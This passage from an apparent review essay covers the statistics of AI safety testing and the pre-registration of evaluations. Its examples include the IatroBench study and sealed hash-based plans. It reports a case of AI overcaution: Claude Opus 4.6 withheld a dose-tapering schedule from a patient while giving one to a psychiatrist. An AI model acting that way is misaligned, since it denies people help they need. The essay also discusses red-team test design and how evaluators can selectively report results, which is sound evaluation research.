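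Larger tests reduce the effect of chance. With 1,000 requests per configuration, the lowest score would average about 4%. But they won't remove real differences between configurations, such as those Zhang found between judge prompts.

### What zero failures can show

The most reassuring result is a test with no failures. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper 95% bound:

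*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. A model that passes all of them could still fail up to 0.57% of the time, or about once in 174 requests.

The bound holds only if the evaluator would have reported the test whatever its result. Suppose the true failure rate is 3% and the evaluator runs 100 trials under each of ten configurations. Each configuration has a 4.8% chance of producing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the ten produces none is 39%. An evaluator who reports only a test with no failures, and claims that the failure rate is below 3%, will be wrong far more often than the stated 5%.

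Kaur gives three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a test: enough trials, test requests that represent real ones, and safe behaviour that carries over to requests outside the test. The number of trials needed depends on how rare the failure is.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials show no failures | Trials needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
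| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. A clean AdvBench result is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost none against a rate of 1 in 10,000, which could still be disastrous if the failure is helping with a biological weapon.

Trials also have to be independent, but benchmark requests often come in groups of paraphrases. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 requests provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. If an expert sends a model 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. For a second trial, the expert or someone else would have to start over.

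Developers may also want to combine clean tests of several safeguards. Suppose a system fails only if three safeguards all fail, and each has passed 1,000 tests, which puts its failure rate at no more than about 0.3%. Multiplying the three bounds gives a system failure rate of at most 1 in 37 million, but only if the safeguards fail independently, and an attack that defeats one may well defeat the others. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a bound that doesn't assume independence, under which the failure rate could be as high as 0.1%. A developer could have reached the same bound with 3,000 clean tests of the whole system.

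Running more trials doesn't correct for unrepresentative requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark requests were much more like one another than like the queries. But most of those users weren't attacking the model, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. Even if they do, a model that refuses a request in its familiar form may answer it in another language or in the past tense.

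### Plans, full results and better tests

Fixing the plan in advance prevents the evaluator from choosing the lowest score after seeing the results. If the evaluator names one of the ten configurations beforehand and reports its result, the reported rate will average the correct 5%. The plan can specify the scorer, the number of attempts and how to treat refusals. Having a plan also makes departures from it easier to see, such as the use of a keyword program in the earlier version of *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

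Registering a plan and following it doesn't show how much the result depends on the plan. An evaluator who registered one of Zhang's 12 judge prompts and followed the plan exactly could report that 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's replies were harmful, while another who did the same with a different prompt could report 37.5%. Readers need the results from all 12 prompts to see how much the choice matters. Vaccaro, who also proposes a registration template for AI experiments, recommends listing every configuration in advance and reporting the results for each. An evaluator could still list only lenient configurations, so outsiders need to see why the evaluator chose them.

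Neither remedy helps if the test measures the wrong thing. Gringras registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, but later realised they tested factual knowledge about AI. Following the plan would have given a precise result about knowledge rather than sycophancy, so Gringras added questions that did test sycophancy in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in another study's test of political misuse. Complying with only one of its ten supposedly harmful requests would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy.

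Evaluators also need better tests for rare failures, because running hundreds of thousands of trials is often impractical. Kaur gives the example of an attack that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The attack is therefore nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the attack succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against an acceptable model. Evaluators can estimate the 90% figure by trying the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report doing this.

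*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each request a continuous risk score instead of counting failures. It then uses the pattern of scores in a small test to predict the worst risks among the far larger number of requests a released model will receive. This could warn of failures too rare to appear in the test, provided that real requests resemble the test requests and the pattern continues at the larger scale.

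## Has pre-registration of AI evaluations been tried?

Some researchers have registered AI evaluations before running them, and others have written templates for doing so. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) includes a table comparing its registered tests with those that took place. The table shows what registration adds and how far a registered study can drift from its plan.

AI researchers took up pre-registration later than psychologists did. The computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen checked the submission rules of the 20 top-ranked AI journals for a column in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's magazine, written in 2019 or later. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports, and Gundersen could not find any about AI.

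Gundersen considered several reasons why AI might not need registered reports and rejected all of them. For instance, 81% of the papers at leading AI conferences reported experiments, so the field isn't mostly theoretical. The drawbacks are practical. Registered reports suit only experiments that test a hypothesis, and a researcher racing to publish a new idea may not want to wait for an extra round of review. Most conferences also review papers once, with a single deadline, which leaves no time to approve a plan, run the experiment and then review the results.

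NeurIPS held workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. Gundersen thought registered reports were better suited to journals, but machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. A company writing a system card doesn't have to meet the requirements of a journal or a conference, so it needs a procedure it can follow on its own.

### PREP-Eval's six phases

Carro and colleagues wrote PREP-Eval as such a procedure. They based it on CRISP-DM, a step-by-step guide to data-analysis projects published in the late 1990s, and added registration. They intend it especially for small and medium-sized teams, but also for large developers and outside evaluators.

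Six cases illustrate the protocol. In one, from 2023, a team led by Stephen Casper tried to make GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, produce false statements. The table shows that study at each of the six phases.

| Phase | What the evaluator does | The GPT-3 study |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | States the purpose, the system under test and what would count as success | Find varied prompts that raise the share of false completions from about 30% to over 70% |
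| 2. Evaluation design | Chooses and justifies the method, the measure and the analysis | Have people label sentences as true, false or neither; train a classifier on the labels; use it to train a prompt generator |
| 3. Project plan | Writes the plan and registers it | About six months of work, with no public registration |
| 4. Data collection | Sets up the test, runs any pilots and collects the full data | 20,000 labelled sentences, then 100 generated prompts and 100 ordinary ones |
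| 5. Data analysis | Explores the data, runs the planned analysis and estimates the uncertainty | 74% of completions false with generated prompts and 30% with ordinary ones, without error bars |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draws conclusions and completes the registration with a final report | Target met, but most of the prompts were about politics |

The protocol has 38 task lists, 24 of which belong to the first three phases, before any data is collected. At the end of phase 3, the evaluator deposits the plan, without sensitive details, in a repository that records the date. The plan can be public or private. In phase 6, the evaluator adds the final report, which must list and explain every deviation from the plan.

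Publishing the plan makes it riskier to run a test first and register it afterwards. If an evaluator already has a reassuring score from one judge model and a reader of the plan asks for a different judge, the evaluator would have to rerun the test and might lose the good result. A private plan gives this protection only if an auditor or someone else outside the team can read it and ask for changes. If a company keeps the plan in its own files, outsiders also have to trust the company about the plan's date.

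Registration under PREP-Eval is a fairly loose commitment. The evaluator files the plan before running pilots in phase 4, and may then adjust the protocol. In phase 5, the evaluator may also change the analysis or the rules for excluding data after a first look at the results. An evaluator who drops unreadable answers after seeing the scores has still followed the protocol, provided they disclose this in the final report. CONSORT gives trial researchers similar freedom, and the COMPare team found that researchers often failed to declare their changes.

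### What a plan would have added to the GPT-3 study

Casper's team wanted varied prompts but had no measure of how varied they were. Most of the generated prompts were about Republicans, Democrats, Russia or Barack Obama, and it is hard to say whether that counts as success. When the team stopped rewarding the generator for variety, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. Writing down a criterion for success would have revealed the lack of a measure before anyone labelled 20,000 sentences.

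The choice of labels also mattered. When Casper's team trained the classifier on labels from ChatGPT instead of people, the share of completions counted as false rose from 17% to 76%, which looks even better than the result with human labels. But those completions showed no particular tendency to be untrue, and many were toxic or nonsense resembling computer code. The team reported this, but a less careful one could have published only the 76%. A pre-registered plan naming human labels as the main measure would have made the switch to ChatGPT labels visible.

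The 70% target shows why the date of a plan matters. Carro and colleagues reconstructed the plan from the published paper, and no public registration shows that the target existed before the team obtained its 74%. The true rate could also well be below 70%, because with 100 prompts the 95% interval around 74% runs from about 65% to 82%. A good plan would specify whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval has to meet the target.

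Five of the six cases apply the protocol to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. They are useful worked examples of filling in the template, but they provide no evidence of how evaluators behave when their published plan leads to an awkward result.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol is a poor fit for very short timelines and for routine evaluations whose methods are already settled. Those exceptions could cover much of a developer's testing in the weeks before a release. But they consider the protocol most valuable when people will rely on the results as evidence, for example in an audit or a high-stakes decision, and releasing a powerful model is surely such a decision. They leave open who would receive the plans and how to protect trade secrets or dangerous information.

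### Exact versions, prompts and pilots

Vaccaro's template covers a narrower kind of study, experiments on the behaviour of AI agents, and is much more specific about the configuration. Evaluators using PREP-Eval give the system's name and version when these are available. Vaccaro asks for the exact identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and the date of access. Researchers using a model that anyone can download also identify the exact file they used.

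Researchers must register their exact prompts, sampling settings, reply length limits and rules for retrying failed requests. If a language model will score the replies, they must also register its version, its instructions and what they will do when it refuses to give a verdict. Registering these details would have stopped an evaluator from choosing among Xinran Zhang's 12 judge prompts after seeing which one made DeepSeek V3 look safest.

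Researchers using Vaccaro's template run pilots before registration, so they have to disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. Under PREP-Eval, but not under this template, they report a change made after a pilot as a deviation in the final report. Vaccaro's template is probably more realistic for AI, because researchers can hardly write a sensible prompt without trying it on a model.

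Disclosing pilots matters because piloting alone can produce a finding. Suppose a researcher is looking for a bias that a model doesn't have, and each version of the prompt has an independent 5% chance of seeming to reveal one. After fifteen versions, the chance that at least one has seemed to is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. If the researcher registers that version and tests it on fresh data, the chance of another false positive is back to 5%. But if the wording itself produces the bias, the result will hold up in the registered test, and readers will need the pilot history to know that it is about one wording out of fifteen.

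Vaccaro also allows researchers to register decision rules for a study run in stages. In one example, researchers add 500 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of a word) if the model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, and switch to a backup set of harder questions if it gets more than 90% right. Such rules suit AI evaluation because nobody knows in advance how well a new model will do. OpenAI replaced some of its older safety tests because its models were scoring close to the maximum. If a developer had registered the score at which it would replace a test, readers could rule out the suspicion that it had dropped the test because the results were unfavorable.

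The template ends with a signed statement that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro acknowledges that people can lie in it. Lying is more tempting than in medicine because an AI evaluator can run the whole experiment in an afternoon, register it that evening and run it again the next day, whereas a drug company would have to hide months of patient visits.

### Trials with human participants

Some questions about AI safety need human participants. To learn whether a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work, researchers can give a random half of them access to it and compare how the two halves perform. PREP-Eval is less suitable for these trials because they study more than the AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering.

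Much of this guidance concerns whether a trial can support its conclusion. People in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, people in the AI group may ignore theirs, and the company may update the model during the trial. Registering an analysis plan doesn't fix these problems. Researchers have to keep the model version constant and monitor which tools participants use.

The guidelines also tighten the threshold for claiming a new causal effect from the usual 5% to 0.5%. With twenty independent outcomes and no real effects, this lowers the chance of at least one false positive from 64% to about 10%. But researchers need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect.

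If researchers can't recruit enough participants, the stricter significance threshold could do harm in a safety study. A drug company usually hopes its trial will find a significant result, but in a trial of whether AI helps people make weapons, "no significant difference" is the reassuring answer. A small trial with a strict threshold is likely to produce that answer even if the AI helps. The guidelines partly address this by asking researchers to emphasise the size of the effect and its confidence interval, so readers can see whether the trial has ruled out a dangerous amount of help or merely failed to find any.

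Researchers have run a registered trial on at least one large question of this type. Gringras cites a 2026 study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, who randomly assigned members of the public to use language models for medical advice or to a comparison group. People who used the models did no better than the comparison group. A benchmark would have suggested much better results, because the models identified 94.9% of conditions when researchers tested them alone.

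### IatroBench: the plan and what happened

IatroBench tests whether a model withholds medical information that a person needs. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 scenarios and collected ten replies per scenario from each of six models, for a total of 3,600. Forty-four of the scenarios form matched pairs, in which a patient asks about a problem in one version and a doctor asks about a similar case in the other.

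In one pair, someone who takes a high dose of the sedative alprazolam has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked, Claude Opus 4.6 declined in all five scored replies to give a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times.

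Gringras had two models score every reply for omission harm, from 0 for giving the person a workable way forward to 4 for completely refusing to engage. The main scorer was Claude Opus 4.6 itself, which followed a detailed protocol that Gringras wrote. The second, Gemini 3 Flash, followed simpler instructions.

Before the main data collection, Gringras registered eight hypotheses and the tests for each on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The paper's appendix lists the departures from this plan.

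| Subject | Registered plan | What Gringras did |
|---|---|---|
| Main scores | Score every main-run reply and leave out pilot data | Scored 245 of the 3,600 main-run replies and added 540 from a pilot |
| Instructions to the models | No system prompt | Added "You are a helpful AI assistant." |
| Whether every model shows omission harm | Average the scores for each scenario, leaving out blank replies | Counted each reply separately and gave blank replies the worst score |
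| Gap between patients and doctors | Test each model separately | Ran those tests and added one that pooled five models |
| Two different causes of omission | Compare models with a statistical test | Described the patterns without the test |
| Accuracy of the main scorer | Compare it with physicians and revise its instructions if agreement was too low | Did not run this check |

The first row affects how to read the whole study. The main scores cover only 7% of the benchmark's 3,600 replies, and 69% of the 785 scores behind the main results come from the pilot that the plan had excluded. Researchers usually exclude pilot data because a pilot can shape the hypotheses and questions, and the same data can't then provide an independent test of them.

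Other departures affected particular results. Gringras reports that all six models showed omission harm, but under the registered test only five did. The exception was GPT-5.2, with a *p*-value of 0.08. The pooled test of the gap between patients and doctors gave a *p*-value of 0.003, but in the registered tests the gap was significant for three of the five models after correction for multiple testing.

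The most serious departure is probably the missing check on the main scorer, because the results depend heavily on which model does the scoring. On average, omission harm was 0.38 points higher for patients than for doctors when Claude Opus scored the replies, and 0.22 points higher when Gemini did. For Claude Opus's own replies, the gap was 0.65 points with Claude Opus as the scorer and 0.06 with Gemini.

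Two physicians, one of them Gringras, scored 100 replies, but Gringras compared their scores with Gemini's. Claude Opus had scored only seven of those replies. It gave the seven an average omission-harm score of 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven replies are far too few to support a conclusion. The physicians also used Gemini's instructions, which cap the score at 1 if a reply offers at least one workable step, such as going to an emergency department. The registered check would have shown whether Claude Opus was too harsh or the cap was too generous.

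### Where the plan held

Elsewhere, the plan did restrict what Gringras could claim. GPT-5.2 returned no text for 86 of its 600 replies, and 73 of those blanks came in the doctors' versions of the matched pairs. Nearly all the blank replies had used up the maximum length Gringras set. If blanks get the worst score, GPT-5.2 appears to favor patients over doctors by 0.52 points. If they are left out, it appears to favor doctors by 0.41 points. A researcher with no plan could have picked either figure, but the plan said to leave blanks out, so readers know that the second is the main result.

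Gringras also predicted that models with more safety training would show larger gaps, and registered a ranking of the models by how much they seemed to have received. The prediction failed: the correlation between the ranking and the gaps was only 0.10 across five models. Since public information about safety training is vague, a researcher who ranked the models after seeing the results could probably have defended an order that fitted much better.

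However, the test had little chance of succeeding, because with only five models the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. Registering a weak test keeps the researcher honest about the result but doesn't make it informative.

A plan can also leave room for choice if it sets two standards for the same result. Gringras predicted that models would do little harm in the six IatroBench scenarios where caution is the right response. The plan set a target of no more than 1 point of omission harm, but also a looser rule that the upper end of the confidence interval should not exceed 1.5. The average was 1.15, which missed the target, but the upper end was 1.37, which met the looser rule. Gringras reports both results and counts the hypothesis as supported.

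Registration did not improve the study's record-keeping. Gringras did not keep the full records for the 245 main-run scores, so outsiders can't recalculate some of the results. A footnote also corrects earlier versions of the paper, which had compared the two scorers' verdicts on different replies.

Even so, IatroBench gives readers more information about its departures from the plan than most of the medical trials that COMPare examined. Gringras lists them in one place, so readers don't have to make the slow comparison that the COMPare team did, though they can still check the list against the registered plan. Without the plan, the 785 scores would have looked like the intended sample, and outsiders would not have known that a check on the main scorer was missing.

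IatroBench may not be typical of registered AI studies. Gringras also registered *Safety Under Scaffolding* and, with Salahshoor, *Frontier Lag*, so these three examples partly reflect one researcher's habits. *Frontier Lag* likewise reported that the data did not support one of its registered hypotheses. Gringras and Salahshoor had also committed in advance to naming individual papers only as good examples, so they could not single out papers for criticism after seeing the results.

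### Registration by government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before and after release, has said that it uses pre-registration to work faster while maintaining quality, according to Carro and colleagues. A team that agrees on its tests and analysis before a model arrives has less to argue about once it has the model. It could also reuse the plan for several models, which would reduce the planning needed for each. However, Carro and colleagues warn against using their own protocol on very short timelines.

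The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes how little time there can be for testing. The quickest tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. A worrying or surprising result leads to another week or two of closer testing by people, and the most serious cases get several weeks of work by experts.

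This arrangement resembles Vaccaro's staged design, but "worrying or surprising" leaves a lot to judgement. A registered version would specify the score that triggers the next stage. The institute's stated long-term goal is to define in advance which results would put a model above a threshold for dangerous abilities. Setting the score early matters because a threshold is easiest to change when a model has just crossed it and a company is waiting to release the model.

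The institute also has testers look for the best prompts and tools on one set of tasks and measure the model on another. Testers can then try as many prompts as they like on the first set without inflating the score on the second. Machine learning researchers already split tasks this way routinely. The split gives some of the protection of a registered plan, but it doesn't stop anyone from running several final tests and reporting only one.

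Carro and colleagues propose that developers make a similar distinction by stating at the start which tests they will use to track a model's progress and which they will save for the finished version. This would help with counting unreported evaluations, because a developer could leave progress checks out of its system card without raising suspicion but would need to explain a missing final test.

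### Has registration made AI results more accurate?

These examples can't show whether pre-registration changed what researchers reported, because nobody knows what they would have reported without it. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Vaccaro measured the effect of pre-registration on AI results. Both argue from experience in other fields, where the evidence is weaker than their papers suggest.

Vaccaro writes that pre-registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, citing three psychology papers. One concerns registered reports, in which a journal peer-reviews the plan and promises to publish the results, but Vaccaro's template requires neither. In another, van den Akker and colleagues studied ordinary pre-registration, which is closer to Vaccaro's proposal, and found neither smaller effects nor more null results.

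AI researchers could measure the effect of registration more directly than medical researchers can, because they can often rerun a published evaluation to check whether it made a model look too safe. If an evaluator had published the lowest of ten scores, about 2% when the true rate was 5%, rerunning that configuration would give about 5%. If scores from unregistered evaluations changed more when rerun than scores from registered ones, that would be evidence that registration reduces selective reporting.

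Researchers comparing registered with unregistered evaluations would have to rerun each one with different prompts and judges as well as with the original settings. Repeating the original settings would show only whether the evaluator had selected a favorable chance result, not whether they had picked a lenient configuration. The researchers would also need access to the original model, which is easiest if its weights are public. People who choose to register may be more careful anyway, which would bias the comparison. A conference workshop could avoid this bias by asking a random half of its authors to register their evaluations, then rerunning all of them.

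## Which parts of the medical system do not carry over?

A failed AI test is easier to hide than a failed drug trial. A drug trial leaves behind hospital records, ethics approvals and patients who remember taking part, while an AI evaluator can run a test in an afternoon and leave no trace outside its own computers. AI tests also differ in ways that matter for registration. Some look for failures that nobody has thought of yet, some would be dangerous to describe in public, and the model may change before testing is finished.

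### Could the evaluator have run the test first?

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) used language models in place of people in economic experiments. Vaccaro quotes the paper's argument against pre-registering such work. The paper argues that ordinary experiments are expensive, which discourages researchers from repeating them until they get the result they want. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of pre-registering it.

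Horton and colleagues don't deny that researchers could try many prompts and report the best one. In a February 2026 version of the paper, they recommend two other remedies: showing results under many variations of the prompt and publishing the code. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4 how fair it is for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They then repeated the experiment in ten other languages, with ten reworded scenarios, and with ten scenarios GPT-4 had written to produce different answers.

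Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the low cost, because if expense no longer discourages researchers from searching for a good result, something else must. Published code lets others repeat the final version of an experiment, but it doesn't show the versions the researcher tried and dropped. Vaccaro compares AI experiments with systematic reviews, which pool published studies. Reanalysing those studies costs almost nothing, yet registries of reviews such as PROSPERO are widely endorsed, because reviewers could otherwise choose which studies to include after seeing the pooled result.

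The comparison shows that other fields register cheap research, but not that registering it works. A reviewer can also read the studies before registering, so PROSPERO has the same timing problem as AI evaluation. Even so, Vaccaro has the better argument on safety. Horton and colleagues' remedies depend on outsiders rerunning the experiment, and outsiders usually can't rerun a developer's safety evaluation because the test questions are secret or the model isn't public yet.

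A registered plan discourages searching for a favorable result only if the evaluator wrote it before running the evaluation. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, describes researchers who finish an experiment and then register it as if they had not yet run it. They can fake the dates on their data files by changing the computer's clock, and Yamada knew of no way for a journal to catch them. Yamada expected this to suit rich laboratories best, since it means paying for experiments and discarding the failures, but in AI a student could afford to do it.

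Access records can show that an outside tester deposited a plan before trying it on the model. If the tester deposits the plan on Monday and the developer first grants access on Tuesday, the tester can't have tried it beforehand. The records are much less useful when developers test their own models, because they keep the records themselves and have had access all along. For a model that anyone can download, there may be no access records.

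Vaccaro's template also calls for researchers to disclose their pilots. This can be useful, as when Gringras disclosed that most of IatroBench's main scores came from a pilot, but a dishonest evaluator could leave the pilots out. Vaccaro accepts this and argues that a written record makes lying riskier, which is true mainly where someone might later see the logs.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

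*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it, and run the real test on the first eligible model released afterwards. They can't have tested that model before registering because nobody had built it yet.

They tried this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and they assumed the answer was none because public chatbots came later. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, which was about half the time. They ran 11 configurations on each model and counted a false finding whenever the result was at least 3 percentage points too high.

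Across 20 models, the false finding disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. Thomas and colleagues registered their own study in March 2026, and 6 of 7 false findings disappeared on the first eligible model released afterwards. The wait for a new model would be tolerable for most research, since someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible one.

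In the diet task, 73% of false findings disappeared, but chance could explain this. Only 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) were false findings, so about 76% of them would have disappeared if each model's result were independent of the last. The protocol may therefore have removed mainly lucky results, which a fresh test on the same model could also have removed. In the review task, false findings carried over about twice as often as independence predicts, which suggests that some configurations produce false findings in several models in a row.

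A safety evaluator usually needs to know about one particular model and can't test its successor instead. A developer could still register a test plan before it finishes training the model. That would solve the timing problem, but the developer could then train the model to pass, so the testers would have to keep the questions from the people training it.

As another safeguard, Yamada suggests having a laboratory with no stake in the result run the experiment. The journal would send it the registered plan without naming the original researchers. This would be expensive in psychology, and Yamada discusses who might pay for it. Independently rerunning an AI test is often cheap. The low cost makes secret trial runs easy, but it also makes them easier to expose, provided that the developer gives the second team access.

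### Plans that reveal too much

Drug companies worry that a public registry entry will help their rivals. In AI evaluation, publishing the plan can also spoil the test. If the plan includes the questions, a developer could train on them, or they could end up in a later model's training data by accident. Readers of a plan for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons might also learn what to ask it.

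A forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, points out that leaving dangerous projects out of a registry might not help. The gaps could show a novice where to look, and registering a project but never publishing it might reveal that the result was dangerous. The post concedes that the argument about gaps proves too much, since it would count against any clear overview of a field. It still concludes that a registry probably isn't worthwhile, and suggests small grants for writing up negative results instead.

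These are good reasons to keep the details secret, but weaker reasons to hide that a test exists. Developers already announce that they test their models for help with biological weapons. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from a public entry listing the developer, the model, the general type of danger and the date, and outsiders could use it to notice if the result never appeared.

Evaluators can keep the rest confidential with a sealed registration, which works as follows.

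1. The evaluator writes the full plan, including the questions, the configuration, the scoring rule and the result that would count as a failure, and adds a long random string of characters.
2. Software converts the file into a hash, a short code of fixed length. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash. Cryptographers designed functions such as SHA-256 so that nobody could feasibly recover the file from the hash or write a different file with the same one.
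3. The evaluator deposits the hash with an independent service that records the date.
4. The evaluator runs the test.
5. The evaluator releases the plan and the random string, either to everyone or to a trusted body. Anyone who has them can recompute the hash, and a match shows that the plan hasn't changed since the deposit.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, a developer who knew everything in the plan except the pass mark could hash 101 versions, with pass marks from 0 to 100, and see which one matched.

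Software for this already exists. Manifund's *PRML*, a funding appeal by the developer of one such system, describes a file with nine fields, a SHA-256 hash, a timestamp from an independent authority and an optional entry in a public log. The developer says the system shows only that the evaluator set the pass mark first, not that the result is correct.

The timestamp shows when the plan existed, but proving that the plan came before the test requires a separate record of when the test was run. The developer describes the lack of a standard link between the plan and the run as the main remaining technical gap. Until someone closes that gap, a sealed plan needs the same access records as a public one.

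### Ten sealed plans and one opened

A sealed registration also can't show that the evaluator deposited only one plan. Yamada uses the term "overissuing" for registering many similar experiments and reporting only the successful ones. A developer could seal ten plans, each naming a different configuration, run all ten tests and open only the plan with the lowest score. That plan's hash would match and its date would be genuine. In the earlier example of ten tests with 100 requests each, selecting the lowest score would turn a true harmful-reply rate of 5% into a reported rate of about 2%.

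Readers of a public registry can count a company's entries. Sealed deposits should be countable too, so each should carry the depositor's name and a running number, and the depositor should have to open or account for every one by a fixed date. A company that left nine plans unopened would then look suspicious. It could still spread its deposits across several services, so this protection also depends on who holds them.

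Keeping a plan secret also prevents feedback on it, which Carro and colleagues expect to discourage evaluators from registering a test they have already run. Nobody can comment on a plan from its hash alone, so at least one trusted outsider would have to read the plan before the test.

Few evaluators use any of this yet. The system's developer wrote on Manifund that adoption is "close to zero", and notes that the software behind *Evaluation Cards* found no pre-registration information for any of its 635 benchmarks. The developer also read 29 published case studies from an AI testing programme in Singapore that asks participants to publish their pass marks. Only three of them gave enough information for a reader to work out the rule for passing.

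One assurance firm told the developer that it didn't need a hash because its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That is reasonable when the client trusts the firm, but it doesn't help a member of the public who reads the result later and hasn't seen the plan.

The project has also had to amend one of its own plans. Its developer had promised to judge by 1 December 2026 whether other evaluation software had adopted the system, but then moved the deadline to 1 February 2027 and added paying customers to the criteria. The project's page records both changes, and a hash of the first version would have revealed them even if the page had not. Readers would still have to decide whether the reasons for them were good.

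### Looking for failures nobody has predicted

In red-teaming, people or automated attackers try to make a model misbehave in any way they can. Red-teaming has no primary outcome to register because its purpose is to find problems nobody has listed. Gundersen considers registered reports useless for exploratory research, and Carro and colleagues say their protocol doesn't suit purely exploratory analyses.

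How much an advance plan matters depends on what the red team finds. If the team gets a model to explain how to disable a factory's safety system, readers don't need the plan, because others can repeat the prompts. Kaur notes that a reproduced failure shows a model can produce the harmful output, but a clean test can hardly show that it can't. If the team reports finding nothing serious, readers need to know how hard it looked, which the team can commit to in advance.

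Kaur recommends registering the types of harm, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria. For red-teaming, an entry might look like this.

| Item | What the team commits to | Later choice that would become visible |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and evading oversight | Dropping a subject in which the model did badly |
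| Effort | At least ten separate campaigns of 20 hours, with named tools | Ending early when the release date approaches |
| Unit | One campaign counts as one trial | Presenting 1,000 related prompts as 1,000 trials |
| Failure | Instructions that a second expert judges usable | Reclassifying a bad reply as harmless |
| Stopping rule | Stop after ten campaigns unless a lead needs more work | Stopping after a lucky clean stretch |
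| Repairs | Restart the count after each repair, and report every count | Reporting only the last, clean count |

The rule for when to stop testing can change the result a team reports. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in 1% of independent attempts. A run of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of producing no harmful replies (0.99^100). A team that keeps starting new runs until one produces no harmful replies has a 90% chance of getting such a run within five tries, and can then truthfully report a test with no failures in 100 attempts.

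The rule should set a minimum number of campaigns, not a maximum. Real attackers don't stop after ten, and a tester who has nearly broken a safeguard should keep going.

The unit being counted also has to be clear from the start. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a reply judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce a harmful reply, but not the share of replies that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

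A team can even register how much reassurance it needs. Suppose it begins with even odds between two possibilities, that the model's failure rate is an unacceptable *p* or an acceptable *p*/2. After *n* independent trials with no failures, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate are

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, these odds should fall to 1 in 100 before release. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean trials when *p* is 1% and 9,204 when it is 0.1%. A company that had registered the figure of 100 couldn't quietly lower it to 10 when the release date arrived.

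Registration therefore suits red-teaming when a developer cites a lack of findings as evidence of safety, because the developer should then be able to show what the testers had agreed to do. Testers should still be free to look for anything and report whatever they find. If they discover an unexpected behaviour, they can follow Vaccaro's advice and label the finding exploratory, then register a separate test to see how common the behaviour is.

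### Models that keep changing

A pill tested in 2000 is chemically the same today, but a developer may save dozens of versions of a model during training, run the same test on each and keep training after release. A trial is registered prospectively if it is registered before the first participant enrolls. Continuous training has no equivalent moment, so it is unclear what would count as prospective registration for a model.

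Some medical deadlines would be useless for AI evaluations. The AI Security Institute's quickest tests take only a few days, so an evaluator given the 21-day grace period that US law allows for registering a trial could run the whole test, read the results and still register on time.

An evaluator can specify the test in advance without naming the models it will cover. Thomas and colleagues recommend criteria precise enough for a stranger to decide whether any new model qualifies. Their registration covered general conversational models from four companies and excluded small or specialised versions. Six days later, xAI released Grok 4.20, which qualified. They had also registered what to do if a model gave too many unusable answers. A developer could similarly commit in its plan to reporting the result for the exact version it releases, however many earlier versions it had tested.

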